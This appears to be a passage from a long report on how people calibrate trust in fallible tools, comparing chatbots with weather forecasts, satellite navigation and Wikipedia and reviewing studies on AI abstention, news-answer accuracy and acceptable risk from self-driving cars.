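A developer can make calibration easier by having the tool decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot would get 80 out of 100 tax questions right. If it declines 25 of them, including 15 that it would have got wrong, it gives 75 answers, of which 70 are right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 93%. A user who follows every answer now acts on five wrong ones instead of 20, without having learned to recognise any of them, but also misses ten right answers.

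This works only if people still listen to the answers they get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group always got advice. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the eight decisions it showed "No advice available". Participants in both groups never found out whether their choices were good.

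Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially skilled (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

Self-rated experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give any. Everyone else accepted slightly less, and although that drop wasn't statistically significant, the difference between the two groups' reactions was. Wolczynski and colleagues explain the experts' reaction by saying that weighing advice that conflicts with one's own opinion is tiring, and that people get a rest from it when the AI occasionally declines.

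The experts may have been responding to the absence of annoying advice rather than to the AI's modesty. On two decisions where the AI could have declined, it told the comparison group to pick the other good option, even if they had already chosen well. Someone confident about money might take that as pointless second-guessing and stop listening.

The experiment also measured only one of the two shares that make up calibration, the share of right advice that people followed. All of the AI's advice was sound, so the experiment couldn't show whether these people would have rejected wrong advice. The AI stayed silent at random, so its silences carried no information about when it was likely to be wrong. If the experts came to think more highly of its advice because it seemed selective, they were mistaken. A developer could exploit this by making a chatbot decline a few questions just to seem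 selective.

### Errors people notice in the news and errors that auditors find

News is one of the few subjects on which researchers have both asked users how often they notice errors and had experts grade the answers. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, and another 20% did so rarely. Of everyone who got news this way, even rarely, 57% said they at least sometimes saw information they thought was inaccurate.

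The best-known audit is the European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including the BBC, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and marked the answers. The test covered 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

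| Problem found by the journalists | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

The 57% and the 45% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of answers. If one answer in five has a major accuracy problem, a person who reads five answers has a 67% chance of meeting at least one, and a person who reads ten has an 89% chance. At that rate, almost every regular reader would run into errors repeatedly. Yet 43% of the people in Haner's survey did not report seeing inaccurate information even sometimes. Either these people ask easier questions than the journalists did, or the chatbots have improved, or these people are missing many of the errors.

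All three are probably true to some extent. The audit is more than a year old, and its average hides large differences between products. The EBU (2025) found significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than twice the rate of the other assistants, mainly because of its sourcing. There were already signs of progress, since a BBC study in February 2025 had found significant issues in more than half of the answers, according to DW, one of the broadcasters in the audit. The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the audit, and in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

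The markers also had an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU is campaigning for rules that would make AI companies responsible for the accuracy of their news. The marking could still be right, but a journalist may well call a missing attribution significant when an ordinary reader wouldn't care.

Readers are especially unlikely to notice problems with sources, which were the most common serious fault in the audit. An answer can attribute a claim to the wrong broadcaster and still read well, and the reader finds out only by opening the link. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so most users would miss these errors.

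People can also mistake accurate information for errors. Haner's question was about information that people *think* is inaccurate, so a reader who refuses to believe a true report about a politician they like would count as noticing a mistake. The 57% may include many such false alarms, and a survey can't exclude them unless someone checks the answers people saw.

Many of these readers doubt their own judgement. According to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarised the same survey, 29% of people who get news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true, 36% said it was difficult and 34% weren't sure. People without feedback were poor at telling true claims from false ones in the experiments, so the 29% who found it easy may have the most to learn.

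## How AI tools compare with weather forecasts, satellite navigation and Wikipedia

People used fallible aids long before chatbots. They plan weekends around weather forecasts they complain about, and they follow satellite navigation that has sent them the wrong way. Many teachers once told students to avoid Wikipedia, but it is now an ordinary place to look things up.

Five features affect how comfortably people can accept a tool's mistakes: whether they soon learn the outcome, whether the output comes with a statement of uncertainty, whether the errors follow a pattern people can learn, how easy the output is to check, and who is responsible for mistakes. Weather forecasts do well on almost all of these, while chatbots do well on some of them for some tasks. The way people treat the older tools therefore can't fully predict how they will come to treat AI.

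### What a 70% chance of rain means

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. A dry day after such a forecast is not evidence of a mistake, because about three in ten of those days should be dry. This differs from trust calibration, which is about the user's beliefs.

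Testing the forecaster therefore takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and the days are independent, between 61 and 79 of them will be wet about 95% of the time. A forecaster who gave the same forecasts and saw 95 wet days would be badly calibrated, though people who read "70%" as "it will rain" would probably be pleased with the forecasts.

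Forecasts can be calibrated and still be useless. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A calibrated forecaster who gives 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest helps a great deal.

A probability also lets people with different amounts at stake make different decisions from the same forecast. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average when the chance of bad weather is greater than C/L. Someone who can spend $1,000 to avoid a $6,000 loss should take the precaution when the chance is above 16.7%. If the loss is $2,000, the chance has to be above 50%.

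LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested whether ordinary people can use probabilities in weather forecasts. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's low temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others saw advice from a computer aid that followed the best possible rule, which was to recommend salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

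| Forecast | Average loss per night compared with the best decisions | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

People who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, although the forecasts were no more accurate. One likely reason is that a forecast of "a 25% chance of freezing" doesn't look wrong when the night turns out warm. Participants who saw only a temperature seem to have guessed that it was uncertain, since the most common cut-off for salting was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. But they couldn't tell how uncertain it was.

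These results come from the 150 participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Another 134 began with forecasts whose average error was twice as large, and for them the extra information made no significant difference. They also trusted the accurate forecasts less when they later saw them (2.36, compared with 2.86 for those who saw them first), so early errors can evidently reduce trust even after forecasts improve.

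Percentages also had a drawback. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw the percentage salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. A one-in-five chance sounds small, and people may not weigh it against a penalty six times the cost of salt.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

The computer aid gave the best possible advice, but students who had it did not do significantly better than those who had only a temperature forecast. On average, the students with the aid stopped following it after three nights. Almost 60% of its recommendations to salt the roads came before nights that stayed above freezing, so following it must have felt like a waste of money.

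LeClerc ran another experiment to test whether fewer false alarms would help. The penalty was now $5,000, so the best rule was to salt at a 20% chance of freezing. The aid's cut-off differed between groups, and half the people with an aid also saw the percentage. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Aid advised salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Trust, advice and percentage |
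|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

People trusted the aids more when false alarms were rarer, a cry-wolf effect also found in laboratory studies of alarms. But they were most likely to follow the aids with the two middle cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 20% to 30% tripled missed freezes and did not significantly change trust, how often people followed the advice or the quality of their decisions. Adding the percentage chance of a freeze to the 20% aid worked better, cutting the average expected cost from $1,050 a night to $991, when the lowest possible was $920.

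LeClerc and Joslyn published this experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). They considered the effect of false alarms real but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The false-alarm rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so a wider range might have produced a larger effect.

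Evidence from real tornadoes suggests that frequent false alarms can lead to more deaths and injuries. Roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. The ranges reflect different ways of defining the local false-alarm rate.

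Other field research is less alarming. LeClerc cites an analysis of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. People also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms. Some think official orders don't take their situation into account. During Hurricane Ike in 2008, 40% of residents stayed despite a mandatory evacuation order and a warning of "certain death".

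These findings may be compatible. Suppose 90% of people take shelter when they hear a warning, and only the other 10% are in danger. If false alarms lower the share who take shelter to 88%, the share in danger rises from 10% to 12%, an increase of a fifth. A survey or an experiment might barely detect this change in behaviour, but the change could raise the death toll by as much as Simmons and Sutter estimate. Their result is a correlation, though. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

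Issuing fewer warnings would not clearly help. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and short notice affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by reducing one at the expense of the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later began to require more evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell, but forecasters missed more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit.

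Warnings also take up people's time, even when they work as intended. Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, which values that time at $2.7 billion a year. Someone who waits for confirmation before going down to the cellar saves some of that time but takes some risk.

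The evacuation sirens in Carnation, a small town in Washington state, have repeatedly given false alarms. One resident told Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that she would still feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

If the results of the salting experiments carry over to chatbots, "80% sure" beside a tax answer would help a bookkeeper more than a standard warning under every answer. But to calibrate that number, somebody would have to find out how thousands of tax answers had turned out, whereas weather forecasters find out every morning whether their forecasts were right.

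### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Satellite navigation is usually so accurate that people stop expecting it to fail. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

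According to NTSB (1997), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and compass heading. This method ignores wind and current, so the ship began to drift west of its planned route.

The ship sailed on like this for about 33 hours, longer than the 24 Lee and See give. The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, and the map on the bridge showed the ship exactly on course the whole time. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how the warnings failed. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch alarm, and then showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder alarm.

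The officers relied on another alarm, which would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. After the cable failed, both figures came from the same speed and compass readings, so they always agreed. The hourly positions the officers plotted by hand were no better as a check, because those came from the GPS too. Someone who asks a chatbot to check its own answer may be making the same mistake, since whatever caused an error in the answer could also affect the check.

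The ship carried an independent system, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer said it was not his practice to compare the two systems. The chief officer testified that he did compare them, at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with the buoy he passed at about 7.20 p.m., which was probably one marking a wreck some 17 miles from the shipping lane.

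The chief officer took a radar contact for the buoy at the entrance to the lane because it appeared when and where he expected that buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when the lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the lane, and later blue and white water straight ahead.

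The NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought they didn't need a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for 3½ years. A check is worth less when errors are rarer, but errors at sea are so expensive that a cheap check can still be worthwhile. If comparing the GPS with a second source took $5 of an officer's time (an invented figure), doing it every hour for 3½ years would have cost about $150,000, a small fraction of the cost of this accident.

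The officers also assumed too much from the GPS's long run of good results. Those results were evidence that it worked well with its antenna attached, but not of what the officers would see on the bridge when the antenna failed. They had learned to expect visible trouble because earlier faults had made the radar map jump and set off an alarm.

### Drivers who follow wrong directions

Drivers seem to expect some errors from satellite navigation. In a 2013 survey of 2,220 US adults for the tyre company Michelin, 63% said that GPS had led them astray at least once, according to East Idaho News' *Majority of Drivers Say GPS Has Led Them Astray*. Drivers who used GPS said this had happened 4.4 times on average. That could be a small share of their journeys, but Laptop Mag's *Most Drivers Who Used GPS Got Lost, Michelin Survey Finds* reports that printed maps and directions were still the most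 popular choice for unfamiliar places, at about 40% of people.

In a more recent RAC survey of 1,601 UK drivers, 91% used satellite navigation, though most of them only occasionally. Of the drivers who had ignored its directions to look for a quicker route, 84% said it had worked, according to TaxiPoint's *Local Knowledge Wins*. This figure is probably too high, because a driver who takes a different route never finds out how long the suggested one would have taken. Similarly, METR's programmers never saw how long a task they did with AI would have taken without it.

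Some drivers follow directions into serious danger. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues collected 158 news reports of accidents and other disasters involving navigation devices, including 52 deaths. One driver, told to turn right at night, turned onto a railway line beside the slip road and drove along it for ten kilometres before jumping clear of a train. A Canadian couple who chose the "shortest path" across rural Nevada were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

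Of the incidents where reports showed whether the driver was local, 78% involved someone away from home. This is partly because people use navigation more in unfamiliar places. But people who don't know an area are also less able to notice a bad instruction. One woman who drove into a swamp said she didn't know the area, "so I just thought it was okay". Chatbot users often ask about subjects they don't know well, which makes it harder for them to notice a wrong answer.

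In about half of the incidents with an identifiable technical cause, the satnav had the road in the right place but lacked a detail such as its width, its surface or the height of a bridge. A lorry driver who knows this can watch for low bridges and trust the rest of the route. Such a rule is harder to find for chatbots because they perform unevenly, though "check the references" may be one.

Lin and colleagues can't say how often such disasters happen, because nobody counts them all and newspapers prefer dramatic ones. Wrong directions also didn't cause every accident. In 21 of the deadly incidents, the driver was distracted, sometimes by looking for a restaurant on the device.

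Bad directions can also inconvenience people who didn't ask for them. In the Swiss town of Herisau, drivers looking for a residential street keep getting their cars and delivery vans stuck on a steep hiking trail closed to vehicles, according to SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. Residents then have to deal with the drivers' risky turning manoeuvres.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

Wikipedia, which began in 2001, raised a different worry because anyone could change an article. One entry falsely suggested that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy might have been involved in his assassination. According to UC San Diego's *The Wikipedia vs. Britannica Debate*, Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of *Encyclopædia Britannica*, published a critique called "The Faith-Based Encyclopedia" in 2004. He argued that open editing could never ensure reliability.

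In December 2005, the journal Nature published a comparison of science entries in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Its reporters sent experts 50 pairs of entries, one from each encyclopedia's website, without saying which was which, and received 42 usable reviews.

| Errors found in 42 entries | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
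| Average per entry | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept | 4 | 4 |

Some people concluded from this that Wikipedia and Britannica were about equally accurate, as Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005) reported. The averages hid large differences between entries. For example, the Wikipedia article on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had 19 errors and Britannica's had 8. Several reviewers also found their Wikipedia article confusing and badly organised, which the error count did not measure.

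Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that *Nature* retract its comparison of Britannica with Wikipedia. It argued that the two were not "close" in accuracy, because Wikipedia had a third more errors. It also objected that some of the texts *Nature* had sent to reviewers came from Britannica's yearbooks or its student encyclopedia. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and faulted it for omitting material that the rest of the article covered. Britannica also complained that *Nature* had accepted the reviewers' claims without checking them, including an objection to "Crotone", which Britannica says is the correct name of the Italian town. The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006) reports that the company emailed its letter to 5,000 customers and planned half-page newspaper advertisements.

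Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. It said that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that since the reviewers didn't know which one each text came from, their mistakes should not have favoured either. It added that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

If Britannica was right about every point it disputed, and all of Wikipedia's errors were real, Britannica had at least 62 errors and Wikipedia had up to 2.6 times as many. But checking would surely have removed some of Wikipedia's errors too, so the true ratio for these entries probably lies between 1.3 and 2.6, and closer to 1.3. Either way, Wikipedia was free, and although it was less accurate than Britannica, it was much better than its critics had suggested.

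People came to accept Wikipedia gradually. When Nature surveyed more than 1,000 scientists in 2005, over 70% had heard of it, but only 17% of those consulted it every week. Wikipedia was then the 37th most visited website, and within a few years it was in the top ten. In a 2014 YouGov poll, slightly more people in Britain trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth than trusted BBC journalists.

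The rules on citing Wikipedia changed much less. In 2007, the history department at Middlebury College in Vermont barred students from citing it but still let them read it. Many universities settled on similar advice, and Wikipedia's own rules don't allow editors to use one of its articles as a source for another. People can use an article to find sources, then rely on those sources instead. This is a sensible way to use something helpful but not fully reliable, and the bookkeeper could treat a chatbot's tax answers the same way.

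Checking a chatbot's answer through its references works less well if the references are bad, as they often were in the EBU's audit of chatbots' news answers. A Wikipedia reader who finds a bad reference can delete it for everyone. Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica both corrected entries after *Nature* compared them.

### Where the comparisons break down

A weather service predicts the same few things every day and can check its accuracy the next morning. A bookkeeper might ask a chatbot about a lease, a formula and a birthday message within an hour, so even long experience with the tool may not tell her how reliable its next answer will be.

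Many of a chatbot's errors also look exactly like its correct answers. A driver on a bad route will often see a locked gate or a river ahead, and a forecast of sunshine is plainly wrong when it rains. A wrong tax rule in a well-written paragraph gives no such sign, so it is more like the display on the *Royal Majesty*.

Everyone who opens a faulty Wikipedia article sees the same mistake, so one knowledgeable reader can fix it for later readers. A chatbot's errors can differ between users. If a chatbot gives a bookkeeper the wrong tax rule, a colleague who words the question differently may get the right one, and neither will know that their answers differ. The bookkeeper can correct the chatbot in her own conversation or report the error to its developer, but there is often no public page where other users would see the correction.

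The older tools also changed slowly enough for people to get used to them. The average error of US temperature forecasts for three days ahead fell from about 6°F in 1972 to about 3°F about 40 years later, according to LeClerc. The ship's officers had 3½ years of experience with satellite navigation and trusted it too much. Chatbot users have less chance to get used to their tool, because a new version with different weaknesses may arrive every few months. Much of what they have learned may be about a version that no longer exists.

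It is also less clear who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. The NTSB held a public inquiry into the grounding and divided the blame among the officers, the cruise line and the design of the equipment. If a bookkeeper files a tax return with a wrong figure from a chatbot, the tax office will normally hold the bookkeeper or the client responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody reviews the output before the machine acts on it, as with self-driving vehicles.

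A chatbot can resemble any of the older tools, depending on the task. Users can find out whether its spreadsheet formula works almost as quickly as they find out whether a forecast was right, and they can check a summary with working links much as they would a Wikipedia article. The table describes typical use.

| Feature | Weather forecasts | Satellite navigation | Wikipedia | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
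| Does the user soon learn the outcome? | Yes, usually within days | Partly: a wrong destination is obvious, a slower route isn't | Rarely, unless they look further | Within seconds for a formula, perhaps a year for a tax answer |
| Does the output state its uncertainty? | Often, as a tested probability | Rarely | Sometimes, through notes such as "citation needed" | Sometimes, in words that may not match the real chance of error |
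| Do errors follow a pattern users can learn? | Yes: forecasts get worse further ahead | Partly: missing facts about roads are a common cause | Partly: some articles get much more scrutiny than others | Only partly, and the pattern can change with each version |
| What does a check cost? | Little: look outside or wait | Little for locals, more for strangers | Some time to read the sources | From a few seconds to more than doing the work alone |
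| Who answers for mistakes? | The weather service, which keeps a record of its forecasts | Usually the driver, sometimes also the maker | No single author, but anyone can correct the page | Usually the user, while the developer's share is often unclear |

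## How much error the public will accept from a machine that acts or decides

The bookkeeper can delete a bad email before anyone else sees it. If the tax office uses an AI system to decide whom to audit, she has no chance to check its output first. She didn't choose the system, and she may never learn that it was used.

The bookkeeper may also get none of the benefit when a tax office uses AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials wrongly pick 1% of honest taxpayers for an audit, which costs each of them $1,000 in lost time. An AI system would wrongly pick 2% but save the tax office $50 per taxpayer in staff costs. The savings exceed the extra $10 that the switch costs each honest taxpayer on average, but if the tax office keeps them, the bookkeeper is $10 worse off. She can put up with mistakes from her own chatbot because it saves her own time.

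### Voluntary and imposed risks

Researchers studied such trade-offs long before modern AI, mostly for technologies that can kill people. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr tried to infer which risks people accept from the ones they already live with. Starr assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction.

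In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise Starr's conclusions from data on common industries and activities. Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

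By this reasoning, people should accept far more errors from a chatbot they chose than from a system their insurer chose. But accident statistics can't show whether people approve of a risk, because people may not know about it or may be unable to avoid it.

Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked people directly in 1978. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses said whether each of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, was too risky, acceptable or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor its risk should change. Half of the judgements were "too risky", which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance.

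Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. This time only 26% of the judgements were "too risky". One group first rated the risks of each item and the other its benefits, so the table gives each group's answer for how much safer the item should be. A figure below 1 means people would accept more risk.

| Activity or technology | Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) | Times safer it should be |
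|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 and 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 and 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 and 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 and 7.1 |
| Food preservatives | 17 | 1.1 and 1.4 |

Participants gave handguns the highest risk rating but on average wanted almost no change. They were roughly content with food preservatives and wanted skiing to be much safer, the reverse of what Starr's rule would suggest. With groups of only 33 and 42 people, a few extreme answers could have greatly affected these averages. The 1978 study had also found that people accepted somewhat more risk from more beneficial technologies, but Fox-Glassman and Weber did not.

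Both studies found that people's descriptions of risks vary mainly in two ways, and this result has held up better. "Dread" risks seem catastrophic, fatal and hard to control, while "unknown" risks are new, delayed or poorly understood. *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025) found the same two dimensions in the average ratings of 382 people, though individual ratings fitted the pattern only modestly. According to Slovic and colleagues, dread better predicts how strictly people want the government to regulate something. A self-driving car is new and takes control away from the passenger, so it is likely to seem riskier than its accident record alone would suggest.

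A single accident can also have effects far out of proportion to its death toll. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, and Slovic and colleagues expected few or no later ones, but it badly damaged the nuclear industry. They suggest that people treat an accident as a sign of future trouble. This can be sensible with self-driving cars. A crash caused by one tired driver is little evidence about other drivers, but a software fault in one car may exist in every car in the fleet.

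### When people's feelings affect both judgements

The bookkeeper judges her chatbot's usefulness separately from its mistakes, but research suggests that people don't always manage this. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by consulting their overall feeling about it. People who like a technology see its risks as smaller and its benefits as larger, and people who dislike it do the reverse.

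In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, cigarettes and pesticides. Some had about five seconds for each rating, and others had no time limit. The researchers expected students in a hurry to rely more on their feelings. The correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07.

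In the second experiment, students read short passages about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. A passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered the average risk rating for nuclear power from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits.

The passages changed the judgement they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

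In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and the UK. They found the same inverse link, except that reading about low benefits did not make the risks seem higher. They also point out that neither the original experiment nor their repeat shows that feelings cause the link. For example, people rating the benefits of nuclear power might subtract its risks first, and so give a higher rating after reading that it is safe.

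If people judged a tool's usefulness and reliability by their feelings about it, they would not weigh its usefulness and its errors separately. People who enjoyed a chatbot would call it useful and reliable, and people who disliked AI would call it useless and unreliable. Few people would call it useful but unreliable, yet many do in surveys.

The heuristic probably matters more for some questions than for others. When the students had time to think, their ratings of an item's risks and benefits were almost unrelated. A regular user has had months to notice what a chatbot does well and badly, but a person answering a telephone poll about machines they have never used has a few seconds and little to go on except a feeling. Their answers about self-driving cars or AI judges may therefore depend more on their general attitude to AI.

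### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

The common claim that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), which surveyed 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) then surveyed 549 people in South Korea and analysed their answers together with those from the Chinese survey. The Chinese results in the two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

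The researchers inferred the figure of "four to five times" from the survey answers; no participant stated it. Half the participants answered questions about traffic with human drivers, and the other half about traffic with self-driving cars. Each person saw a series of death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people a year to 1 in 10 million, and said how easily they could accept each one. The researchers then fitted a curve to each group's answers to show how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose.

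These curves show the death rate that a given share of people would accept. The table shows the rates that half of each group accepted, converted to deaths per million people a year.

| Country | Accepted with human drivers | Accepted with self-driving cars | Ratio | Actual traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 85 |
| China | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 188 |

The researchers repeated this for acceptance rates from 30% to 80% and averaged the ratios. The averages were 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China, so "four to five" slightly understates the Korean result. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for damage to property they were 3.5 in both countries.

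The method can turn a small difference in attitudes into a large ratio, because the curves are logarithmic. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the death rate lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points, and that acceptance of self-driving cars is 13 points lower than acceptance of human drivers at every death rate. The ratio is then:

10^(13/20) = 4.5

If the gap were half as large, the ratio would be 2.1, so a few points' difference in how willing people are to tick "easy to accept" could change the result from "twice as safe" to "four times as safe".

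The last column of the table gives a better reason not to treat the figure as a condition for using the cars. Half of the Korean participants would accept no more than 10 deaths per million from human drivers, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the limit that participants there set. People in both countries still travel by road. The Americans in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study also wanted ordinary vehicles to be about five to eight times safer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need the transport. If so, they might also use self-driving cars that fall short of the standard they set in a survey.

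### Why equal safety wasn't enough

To find out why people judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers, Liu and colleagues asked students to imagine a taxi ride. Some read about a human driver and others about a self-driving car, both with "the average safety performance of all human drivers". In a later survey, another 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe. The table gives the Korean results, on scales from 1 to 10.

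| Average rating | Human driver | Self-driving, equally safe | Self-driving, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the driving | 6.19 | 5.14 | 6.02 |
| Fear and dread | 3.45 | 6.44 | 5.36 |
| Acceptance of the risk | 4.57 | 4.01 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.12 | 4.64 | 5.58 |

People accepted the risk of a self-driving taxi less than that of an equally safe human driver. Differences in trust accounted for an estimated two-fifths of this gap in South Korea and two-thirds in a similar study of Chinese students. Fear had no clear effect on acceptance of the risk in either country, though it explained more of the unwillingness to ride than trust did.

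The affect heuristic predicts only part of this. People feared the self-driving taxi much more, but that fear seems to have affected whether they would get in rather than whether they found the risk acceptable. The researchers also measured trust and fear without changing them, so the analysis can't prove that low trust caused low acceptance.

People trusted the self-driving taxi less when they had read that it was as safe as the average human driver. Some may not have believed it. Others may have believed it but worried about which errors the taxi would make. A self-driving car could match the average human driver overall and still fail in situations that any human would handle, just as two tools that are each right 80% of the time can be very different to use.

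Participants rated the taxi that was five times as safe about the same as the human driver for trust and acceptance. Liu and colleagues think this confirms the four-to-five figure, but they didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which might have done just as well. The result does show that better safety can make up for much of the lost trust. It reduced fear less, and participants still feared the taxi much more than the human driver.

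### Does the figure make sense as a safety rule?

The samples give some reason for caution. Interviewers recruited people for the first surveys in places such as parks and shopping malls, and the taxi studies used mainly students. The participants had no experience of self-driving cars. Very small risks are also hard to picture, so someone who ticks different boxes for 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million may have no real sense of the difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge all these problems.

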